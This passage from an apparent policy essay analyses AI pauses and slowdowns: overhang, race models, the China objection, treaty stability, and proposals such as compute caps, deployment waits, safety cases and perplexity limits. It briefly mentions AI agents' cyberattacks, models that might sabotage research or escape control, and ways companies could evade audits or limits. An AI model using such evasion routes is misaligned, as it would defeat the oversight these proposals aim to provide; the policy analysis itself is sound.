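On the other hand, 14 years may be an overestimate if research speeds up as computing power grows. In a variant of Gan's model that allows for this, research would take a little under four years at a tenth of the assumed productivity and a little under five at a twentieth. But computing power would have to grow about 160-fold in the first case and 600-fold in the second, creating an enormous overhang. More chips would also do little for research that is limited by a lack of new ideas.

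If safety research achieves nothing, the result depends on how developers use the time. Cutting the computing power for capabilities research to about 8% would stretch the 18 months to 30 and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models and learn nothing. But a year's pause at the start would lower the chance by almost 5 points. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the lab would then go through the most dangerous stages faster and finish only about five months late.

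This overhang does good if, as Gan assumes, a given advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. Gan acknowledges that the same rush could raise the risk if faster advances are more dangerous, as Belrose believed. Nobody has measured how the danger of an advance depends on its speed, so the growth in chips alone can't settle the argument about overhang.

### Could a pause never end?

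If one year is too short, a pause would have to be much longer, and some critics fear it would last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) gave a 10 to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions.

Some moratoriums end quickly, like the one scientists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. Others become permanent, or nearly so. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month suspension of nuclear power, which became part of a plan to abandon it altogether. A government can also stop a technology without banning it. American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

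AI research might be especially hard to restart after a pause. If companies had to prove that a model wasn't hiding its intentions, Barnett doubted they could do it within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Overhang makes this worse, because people would expect a bigger jump in capabilities after a longer pause, which would give them more reason to extend it.

The German example may encourage someone who thinks alignment needs thirty years, but a pause that long would also need enforcement, which becomes harder as training gets cheaper. Barnett calculated that even if an international ban made chips about ten times more expensive, ordinary hardware progress might bring the price back down within a decade. Better algorithms are even harder to stop, since a small team can find one and share it online. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police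 state, and that the distrust and corruption it created might outlast the pause.

Carlsmith shares part of this worry. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could catch up with a paused frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as data centres to be confident that no such project existed, and he finds the surveillance this would require "extremely scary". But he thinks a large coalition could control computing power well enough to maintain a pause for at least a few years.

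He also expects those first years to be the most valuable for alignment, but that may not hold if alignment needs decades of serial work. People who believe it does therefore have the strongest reason to want a long pause, which is also the kind that is hardest to enforce without oppression.

One commenter on Barnett's essay thought a worldwide tyranny was extremely unlikely, because people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. Barnett replied that about a quarter of humanity already lives in closed autocracies. That figure shows that oppressive governments are common, but not that rival ones would submit to a single authority to stop AI. If the commenter is right, a long pause is more likely to collapse than to become permanent, and the greater danger is again overhang.

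The same commenter pointed out that a pause can do good without being indefinite. In the earlier example with TAI three years away, a two-year pause lowered the risk of catastrophe by 9 percentage points. Suppose such a pause has a 20% chance of becoming open-ended, and a permanent tyranny would be as bad as a catastrophe. The risk of tyranny would then cancel the benefit only if 45% of open-ended pauses led to permanent tyranny. If the chance of a pause becoming open-ended were 50%, the figure would be 18%. This calculation leaves out the people who would die waiting for better medicine, but it shows that a modest risk of tyranny doesn't rule out a short pause.

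Another commenter wanted governments to build a "stop button" now, because they might not be able to build one later. They could then forbid dangerous systems while allowing kinds of AI that experts judged safe, much as a country can ban nuclear weapons tests and still do research for power stations. Barnett didn't object to good rules against dangerous AI, and suggested licences for powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe. But in 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too abstract, and cited GPT-4's good grasp of human morality. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents have made the evidence less abstract, though they don't show that catastrophe is imminent.

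Carlsmith suggests keeping a pause from becoming permanent by including sunset clauses, which end an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it, and by dividing oversight among several independent bodies. He also warns against requiring formal proof of safety before development resumes, since other dangers continue in the meantime. But with a sunset clause, developers would know the end date in advance and could have their chips ready, and the pause may end before alignment is solved. Letting developers resume in small steps, each after an outside review, would avoid both problems. However, the reviewers would have to see each country's most valuable technical secrets, and Carlsmith doubts that the United States and China would trust any international body to keep them.

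## Can one developer or one country hold back alone?

If the United States and China can't find an inspector they both trust, a joint pause may never begin. One country or company could still hold back alone. The usual objection is that this would only give the lead to someone else. How serious that objection is depends on how much the others want to win, how far behind they are, and how much of their progress they copy from the leader.

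### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

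Suppose the teams know each other's skills, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the chance that its AI is safe, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *D*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *D* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore holds back only if *s* is no more than *D*/*e*, which limits how much safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity raises that to 40%.

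More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the winner's AI is safe 33% of the time with two teams and 17% of the time with five. Knowing the teams' skills also makes the race more dangerous. If no team knew anyone's skill, including its own, the winner's AI would be safe 50% of the time with two teams and 20% with five, because a team can't cut its safety precautions to match a rival whose position it doesn't know.

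In that model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) any player can cause one. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and looser restrictions give a better chance of winning. Nobody knows where the safe limit lies. If the loosest player crosses it, everyone loses 1. Otherwise the winner gets a prize and the losers get 0. The prize can be much smaller than 1, and some players may value it more than others.

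In any pure-strategy equilibrium, where each player settles on one choice and none would gain by changing it alone, all players choose the same restrictions, even if some fear disaster more than others. The risk depends on the player with the loosest restrictions, so a player that is stricter than the rest lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore relaxes its restrictions to match. The player that cares most about winning then determines how loose everyone's restrictions are.

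Here is an invented example. Two players each value victory at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe rises steadily from 0 as they loosen their restrictions. Even the safest equilibrium becomes very dangerous if a small advantage is likely to decide the contest:

| Odds of winning for a player whose restrictions are 10% looser | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
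| 1.1 to 1 | 2% |
| 2.6 to 1 | 19% |
| 14,000 to 1 | 70% |

Neither player would accept a risk above 9% even to turn certain defeat into certain victory, but in two of the three cases they end up facing a higher risk than that.

Polborn finds that extra players make this race safer, since one player's small step is less likely to decide the winner. With five players instead of two, the 19% falls to about 16%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the opposite, so we can't tell from theory alone whether one more entrant makes a race more dangerous. But Polborn assumes that the safe limit is the same for everyone, which leaves out the new risks a fifth developer would add in practice, because real developers make different mistakes.

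### The China objection

In a September essay quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a similar limit, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Amodei expects the party-associated projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided a disaster, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

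The objection that China would take the lead applies to a pause by a whole country. If one American company stops while its American rivals are only weeks behind, those rivals would take the lead. The objection to a company stopping alone is that its rivals may be less careful.

In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky doubted that most AI developers want to slow down at all. He rejected the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a joint halt but each gains by racing. He suspected that some people would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. In Polborn's model, one such player is enough to loosen everyone's restrictions. Karnofsky expected only a slight slowdown if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, because others would take the investment and much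 of the talent.

But some people in the race do seem to feel trapped in it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match Liu's specialised programming within a year. Liu sees no point in slacking off, because other companies' models would improve anyway and end Liu's career. Liu also worries about an American lead, much as Amodei worries about a Chinese one. Liu wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it.

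Governments reacted badly to Amodei's proposal. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Donald Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. The Associated Press reports in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering". Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the Chinese commerce ministry calling this further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". One Chinese commentator complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead.

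The complaint has some merit. Chip controls give the United States more time to hold back alone, but they also make it harder to persuade China that a joint slowdown isn't a trick. The two governments are still talking, however. Later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

### How long is the lead?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project estimates the gap at four to eight months. Comparisons of public models can mislead, because American companies have stronger ones that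 they haven't released.

The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies get much of their progress from American ones. They use American algorithms and *distil* American models, which means training their own models on those models' answers. They would soon have less to copy if the American companies stopped.

In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, this becomes a formula. Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and *d* the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader halts, the follower advances at *a* + *dG*, so it slows as the gap shrinks. It draws level after this many months:

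(1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)

If copying at first provides 80% of its progress, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up, compared with six if it copied nothing. Gan took the 12-month figure, which is not a measurement, from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 80% from it.

The risk of theft strengthens this reply to the China objection. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from state spies, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. A country that slowed down while improving its security could gain a longer lead. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lets the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12.

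However, a national pause might drive researchers and investors abroad, much as Karnofsky expects them to move between companies. If they doubled the speed of the follower's own research, the 12 months would shrink to about eight. But they would leave most of their computing power behind, at least at first. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although the numbers depend on what counts as a data centre. A pause that included America's allies would also leave researchers fewer places to go.

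### What a pause by one country can do

Gan follows two countries through the same 18-month stretch as in the earlier models. The follower starts six months behind and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader normally does. Gan then repeats the exercise with a stretch of 36 months. These are the chances of catastrophe anywhere in the world:

| | 18-month version | 36-month version |
|---|---|---|
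| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader alone pauses at the best time and does safety research | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

In either version, the leader can pause for only about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. In the 18-month version, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. A joint pause is much safer mainly because it can last longer.

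These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes, for instance because it uses its AI to prevent a disaster elsewhere. If the other country continues and remains dangerous, the risk in the 18-month version is 99% when both race, 94% when the leader pauses alone, and 79% after a 24-month joint pause. The figures also assume that safety research works quickly, which anyone who thinks alignment is decades away would deny.

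A leader that slows down instead of stopping can hold back for longer, but it has to stay ahead of the follower's own research. In Gan's model, it must put at least 0.85% of its computing power into improving capabilities. With 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

Some cautious rules increase the danger when only one country adopts them. A limit on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the risk to the world from 80% to 97%. A rule that AI research may use only older models raises the world's risk to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, so the follower catches up just as AI becomes most dangerous, and the world has two very dangerous projects instead of one. Spreading the delay more evenly works better. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power for capabilities and 25% for safety throughout, the world's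 risk falls to 41%. Larsen and colleagues' advice to save the delay for the final stretch may therefore suit a joint slowdown better than one by a single country.

### Why agreements get harder to keep

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful pause would need several leading labs in several countries to stop and to verify that the others had stopped. Gan asks how long two governments would voluntarily keep to such an agreement.

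In Gan's example, each government values survival at 1 and control over AI at a further 4, which they would split equally if both paused or both raced. So winning matters far more here than in the example from Polborn's model. After allowing for the costs of development and the chance of catastrophe, each government gets the following:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
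| **You advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both governments do better if both pause than if both race, but each does best by advancing secretly while the other pauses. A government scores 2.5 if both pause and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, but only 1.0 if the other side notices in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because the expected score is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. That chance is enough to deter a government that compares expected scores, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

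The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to detect cheating. In the example, the capability gap stays the same during the pause while both countries' computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it cheats on the first day, 8.6 if it waits a year, and 5.7 if it waits two. Faster detection costs more, and after 18.9 months the inspections cost more than a government gains from the agreement.

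The agreement's end date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost keeps the agreement going for almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries must also do the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts 25.5 months. Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too quick for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

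Nobody knows how much governments value control over AI, so 18.9 months is not a forecast, and the reason for the decline is more informative than the date. In the model, the time to respond shrinks only because computing power grows. An agreement that also froze the supply of chips would prevent that, though better algorithms could still help a party that cheated.

How dangerous the governments believe AI to be matters as much as how well they can monitor each other. In the example, a government that advances alone expects a 20% chance of catastrophe. If we raise that figure and keep the other inputs fixed, a government no longer gains by cheating once the chance reaches 34%, even without inspectors. Two governments that both believed alignment was decades away would have little reason to cheat.

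If only one government believed that a race would be very dangerous, the agreement would be in trouble, because that government wouldn't be tempted to cheat but couldn't deter the other from cheating. Gan notes that when a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart if the other side cheats isn't believable. In the 18-month version, the threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. If alignment is decades away, six months of research won't reduce the danger enough to do that.

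### Does it matter who wins?

If nobody can align transformative AI, a Chinese system would be no more obedient to its government than an American one. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the state that built them.

We can use cases A and B to see how far this reply goes. Suppose a democracy has a 75% chance of winning if it races, and its authoritarian rival is certain to win if it stops. We score a free future as 1, a future under authoritarian control as 0.5 and a catastrophe as 0. In case A, where alignment is tractable, the democracy's AI would avoid catastrophe 85% of the time and the rival's 70%. Racing then has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.70 × 0.5, or 0.725, and stopping alone has one of 0.70 × 0.5, or 0.35, so stopping lowers the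 expected value by 0.375. In case B, where alignment is decades away, the chances of avoiding catastrophe are only 12% and 10%, and stopping lowers the expected value by about 0.05, because catastrophe is likely whoever wins. If authoritarian control is as bad as a catastrophe, only a safe victory by the democracy has any value, and the loss from stopping is 0.75 × 0.85, or 0.64, in case A and 0.75 × 0.12, or 0.09, in case B. Under either scoring, stopping alone loses about a seventh as much in case B as in case A.

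Stopping alone could still be worthwhile in case B if it raised the chance of a long joint pause by at least about 8 percentage points, or about 15 if authoritarian control is as bad as a catastrophe. These figures ignore any time the democracy would gain because its rival would have less to copy.

The China objection is stronger when it is about AI weaker than TAI. A government does not have to solve alignment to build an effective army of drones. It could control such AI well enough to conquer its neighbours or crush dissent long before anyone built a system that could take over from humans. Who leads over the next few years may therefore matter a great deal, even if nobody could control what comes afterwards.

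A pause in frontier research would not leave a country defenceless, though. It could keep using its existing models, making drones and strengthening its defences against cyberattacks. Bauschard stresses that military power also depends on factories, energy, engineers and supply chains, so a lead of a few months in AI models does not necessarily enable conquest. Racing also carries military risks. A report that Bauschard cites warned that if China believed American companies were close to AI with human-level abilities, it might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort.

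Physicists working on the atomic bomb faced a similar choice in 1942, when some feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. Compton later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, though Polborn calls the precision of that figure "pure fantasy". Even Karnofsky's lowest figure for the risk from misaligned AI, 10%, is more than 30,000 times that limit.

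Compton's first reaction is easier to defend if tyranny eventually ends, as Nazi rule did. A dictatorship with obedient AI soldiers and censors might last far longer. But someone who thinks racing brings a 90% chance of catastrophe would still prefer a joint pause, unless they also thought that a pause would very likely lead to such a dictatorship and that living under it would be almost as bad as extinction.

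### Holding back with a lead of months

A single company can stay out of the race or leave it without giving China the lead, as long as other companies in its country remain close to the frontier. If alignment is decades away, the company's absence helps mainly by making a joint pause more likely.

A country can pause alone for perhaps a year, a thirtieth of the time needed if alignment takes 30 years. Pausing also uses up its lead. After six months it has about six months left, and after 12 it has no time to respond if talks fail. It can't move slowly for decades instead, because it has to move fast enough to stay ahead of its closest rival's research.

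The best use of a short lead may be to bargain with it. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The US would risk part of its lead for a chance at an agreement that, in the AI Futures Project's estimate, could provide years and potentially decades of extra time.

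Only an agreement between the leading countries could hold back frontier AI for the decades that serial research might take. The agreement would have to last well beyond the 19 months in Gan's example, so the countries would need to stop their stocks of chips from growing, find much cheaper ways to monitor each other, or each come to believe that winning the race would probably kill them.

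## How much time would the proposed pauses and slowdowns buy?

Most of the proposed pauses and slowdowns would delay very powerful AI by between a few days and two years. A few could last for decades, but they would need far more agreement between the United States and China than the two have reached so far.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab did so. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This ban had no set length and could last for decades if alignment took that long, whereas a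 six-month pause can end before researchers have learned anything useful.

In July 2026, AI industry employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down deliberately. They asked the US government to help develop those tools but did not ask it to start using them, so their request would buy no time by itself. One signatory commented that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

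In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz reported that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to ABC News. Admitting evaluators doesn't itself slow research, but it lets them check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down.

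Amodei's second essay, in November, turned to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
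3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities rise across the industry.

Amodei's method for the fifth is to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

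### The proposals side by side

The table compares these ideas with several from the AI Futures Project, including its international Plan A, and with Plan S, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Lifland estimated the delays from the short waiting periods and from Anthropic's postponed training run. Where a waiting period has two figures, the lower is the delay to AI that fully automates AI research, and the higher is the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

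| Proposal | Likely delay | Who must agree | What someone must check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | At least 6 months | All leading labs, or governments | Size of training runs | A date |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2–3 days | One company | When the run starts | A date |
| 14-day wait before a new model does AI research | 2–4 weeks | One company | Which models do research | The company's decision |
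| The same with a 60- to 90-day wait | 2–5 months | US government | Which models do research | A change in the rule |
| The same with a nine-month wait | Perhaps 9–18 months | US government | Which models do research | A change in the rule |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | Leading companies or US government | What every chip is doing | A longer-lasting agreement |
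| Limit on how well models predict text | No estimate | All frontier developers | Test results and training methods | Better ways to monitor AI |
| Monthly risk limit, or safety cases | As long as the risk is too high | US government | Evidence that a model is safe | Assessors' approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | As long as the law lasts | Congress and president | Compliance by US developers | Repeal |
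| Plan A | About a decade | US, China and others | Chips and AI research | Gradual progress under the agreement |
| Plan S | Decades if necessary | US, China and others | Chips, training and research | Knowing how to build AI safely |

The figure for a nine-month wait is a rough extrapolation from Lifland's estimates for shorter waits, where the delay is about one to two times the length of the wait. All the estimates of delay depend on uncertain models of how AI speeds up AI research.

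### Keeping new models out of the laboratory

Suppose a company finishes a powerful model in January. Under a three-month wait, it could sell the model to customers immediately but couldn't use it to help build the next one until April. Until then, its researchers would have to use an older, less capable model. The wait would slow the cycle in which AI helps build better AI, and give people time to notice whether the new model might sabotage the research.

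Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay AI progress much more than its six-week postponement of a training run. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep finding improvements in the meantime and can use them when the run starts. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

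Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The AI Futures Project has proposed nine months. Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If companies could exempt minor updates, they might split one large improvement into many small ones and avoid most of the delay.

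The main weakness is that the rule creates another overhang, because the company would have better models that it could start using all at once if it abandoned the rule. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a company might use a rival's newest public model for its research, or let a supposed customer do the research and pass back the results. As Gan found, a rule like this can increase the danger to the world if only the leading country adopts it.

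### Capping the computing power for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, a company starts out using 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on the research share from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that may follow when AI takes over AI research.

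The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, which model it used and what data went in. It would then classify the jobs, counting as capabilities research anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also helps safety. In the full version of Dean and Larsen's (2026) proposal, the company would publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen want companies eventually to include these figures in their financial disclosures, so that executives who lie about them face real penalties.

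Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. A company could rent chips elsewhere or label capabilities work as safety work. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports using 15%, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap.

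The cap also loosens as companies buy chips. If a company's total computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's example of an agreement between two countries, 15% of the new total would match 64% of the old one after a little over a year. The company would then be doing as much capabilities research as before the slowdown, though still far less than without a cap. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests instead limiting research to 10% of what companies spent on computing power at the end of 2026, or to nothing. That limit wouldn't grow as companies bought more chips.

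Audits would be useful even if governments chose another method. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can secretly break almost any rule by using chips that the auditors don't know about. An inspector therefore has to know what all the company's chips are running to be sure that a new model isn't doing research.

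*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favours a cap over a waiting period but would ideally combine them, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more lasting benefits. If one is much easier to get adopted, it recommends pushing for that one.

### Stopping when the risk is too high

Caps and waiting periods limit research whether or not a particular model is dangerous. A rule could instead limit the danger itself. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a law that allows a company to create at most a 1% risk of human extinction or a similar disaster each month, as judged by independent assessors. Companies would then gain by using safer methods, even if those methods were ten times less efficient.

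Limiting the risk of catastrophe to 1% a month is too loose for a problem that lasts decades. If developers reached that limit every month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 11% after a year and 70% after ten. Keeping the ten-year risk to 10% would require a monthly limit of about 0.09%. Assessors would then have to distinguish between very small risks, and Westover doubts that they can yet measure even large ones reliably.

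A *safety case* is a structured argument that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If safety cases are required, a company has to convince outside auditors and stop if it can't. Amodei's fifth principle is close to this. In theory, this requirement suits a decades-long problem better than any fixed delay, because honest auditors would keep rejecting the safety case until somebody knew how to align the model.

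Westover expects safety cases to work less well in practice. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the decision would come down to judgement, under great pressure to carry on. Companies would probably continue dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". Safety cases may also stop development too late. Even if a company knew where the danger began, planning to stop just short of it would be a bad idea, because stopping might be harder than expected. A spy could also steal the nearly finished model, or the recipe for it, while the company was still preparing its case.

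Westover also worries that safety cases could stop development for too long, letting an adversary pull ahead and delaying the benefits of AI. This is consistent with fearing that they would stop nothing, since different auditors might err in different directions. But someone who thinks alignment is decades away would see a very long stop as a sign that the auditors were doing their job.

### OpenAI's limit on prediction

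In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes measuring the frontier by how well models predict text. A language model gives a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better models have lower scores. If *q* were always one half, the log-perplexity would be about 0.69.

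Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear when OpenAI's models score about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits until they can monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for passing a limit is that developers have found a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Models may approach any such limit quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. If developers agreed on a series of limits that close together, they would need to make a major advance in monitoring AI every couple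 of months, or wait at each limit until they did.

Comparing companies' models would also be difficult. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. A naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. A shared test with a common unit could fix this, but it wouldn't stop deliberate cheating. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a brilliant model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and so comply with any limit. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

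Larsen, Lifland and Westover are more worried that log-perplexity measures only pre-training. Companies also improve a model afterwards, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. They think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers this way. A company could then obey the limit while its AI worked out how to build something much smarter.

They still support the limit. They accept that it would create an overhang of unused ideas, but argue that it is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. Agreeing on any limit would also create a standard to tighten later.

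### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies should be designing these rules. Karpf accepts that Amodei sincerely worries about AI, but says everything in the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead. For example, the government would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

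Karpf is especially critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator instead earns as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf likens this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as an independent check on the energy company Enron.

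Amodei's November essay answers part of this criticism. He now says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he wants the government to be able to block training. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also opposes weakening the existing rules that make companies pay for harm they carelessly cause. But a law that requires evaluators wouldn't by itself keep them independent. Somebody other than the companies would have to pay them well, and perhaps bar them from joining a frontier company for some years. These problems are a reason not to let a company that sells AI decide how fast AI should advance, but they don't show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

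Companies that slow down together may also be breaking the law, because competition law usually forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said companies needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance.

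A law that ordered every company to slow down would largely avoid this problem, since each would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Two academics whom Stanton interviewed disagreed about their chances of regulating it. One expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation, so Democrats would need enough votes to override the veto. The other thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might now cooperate.

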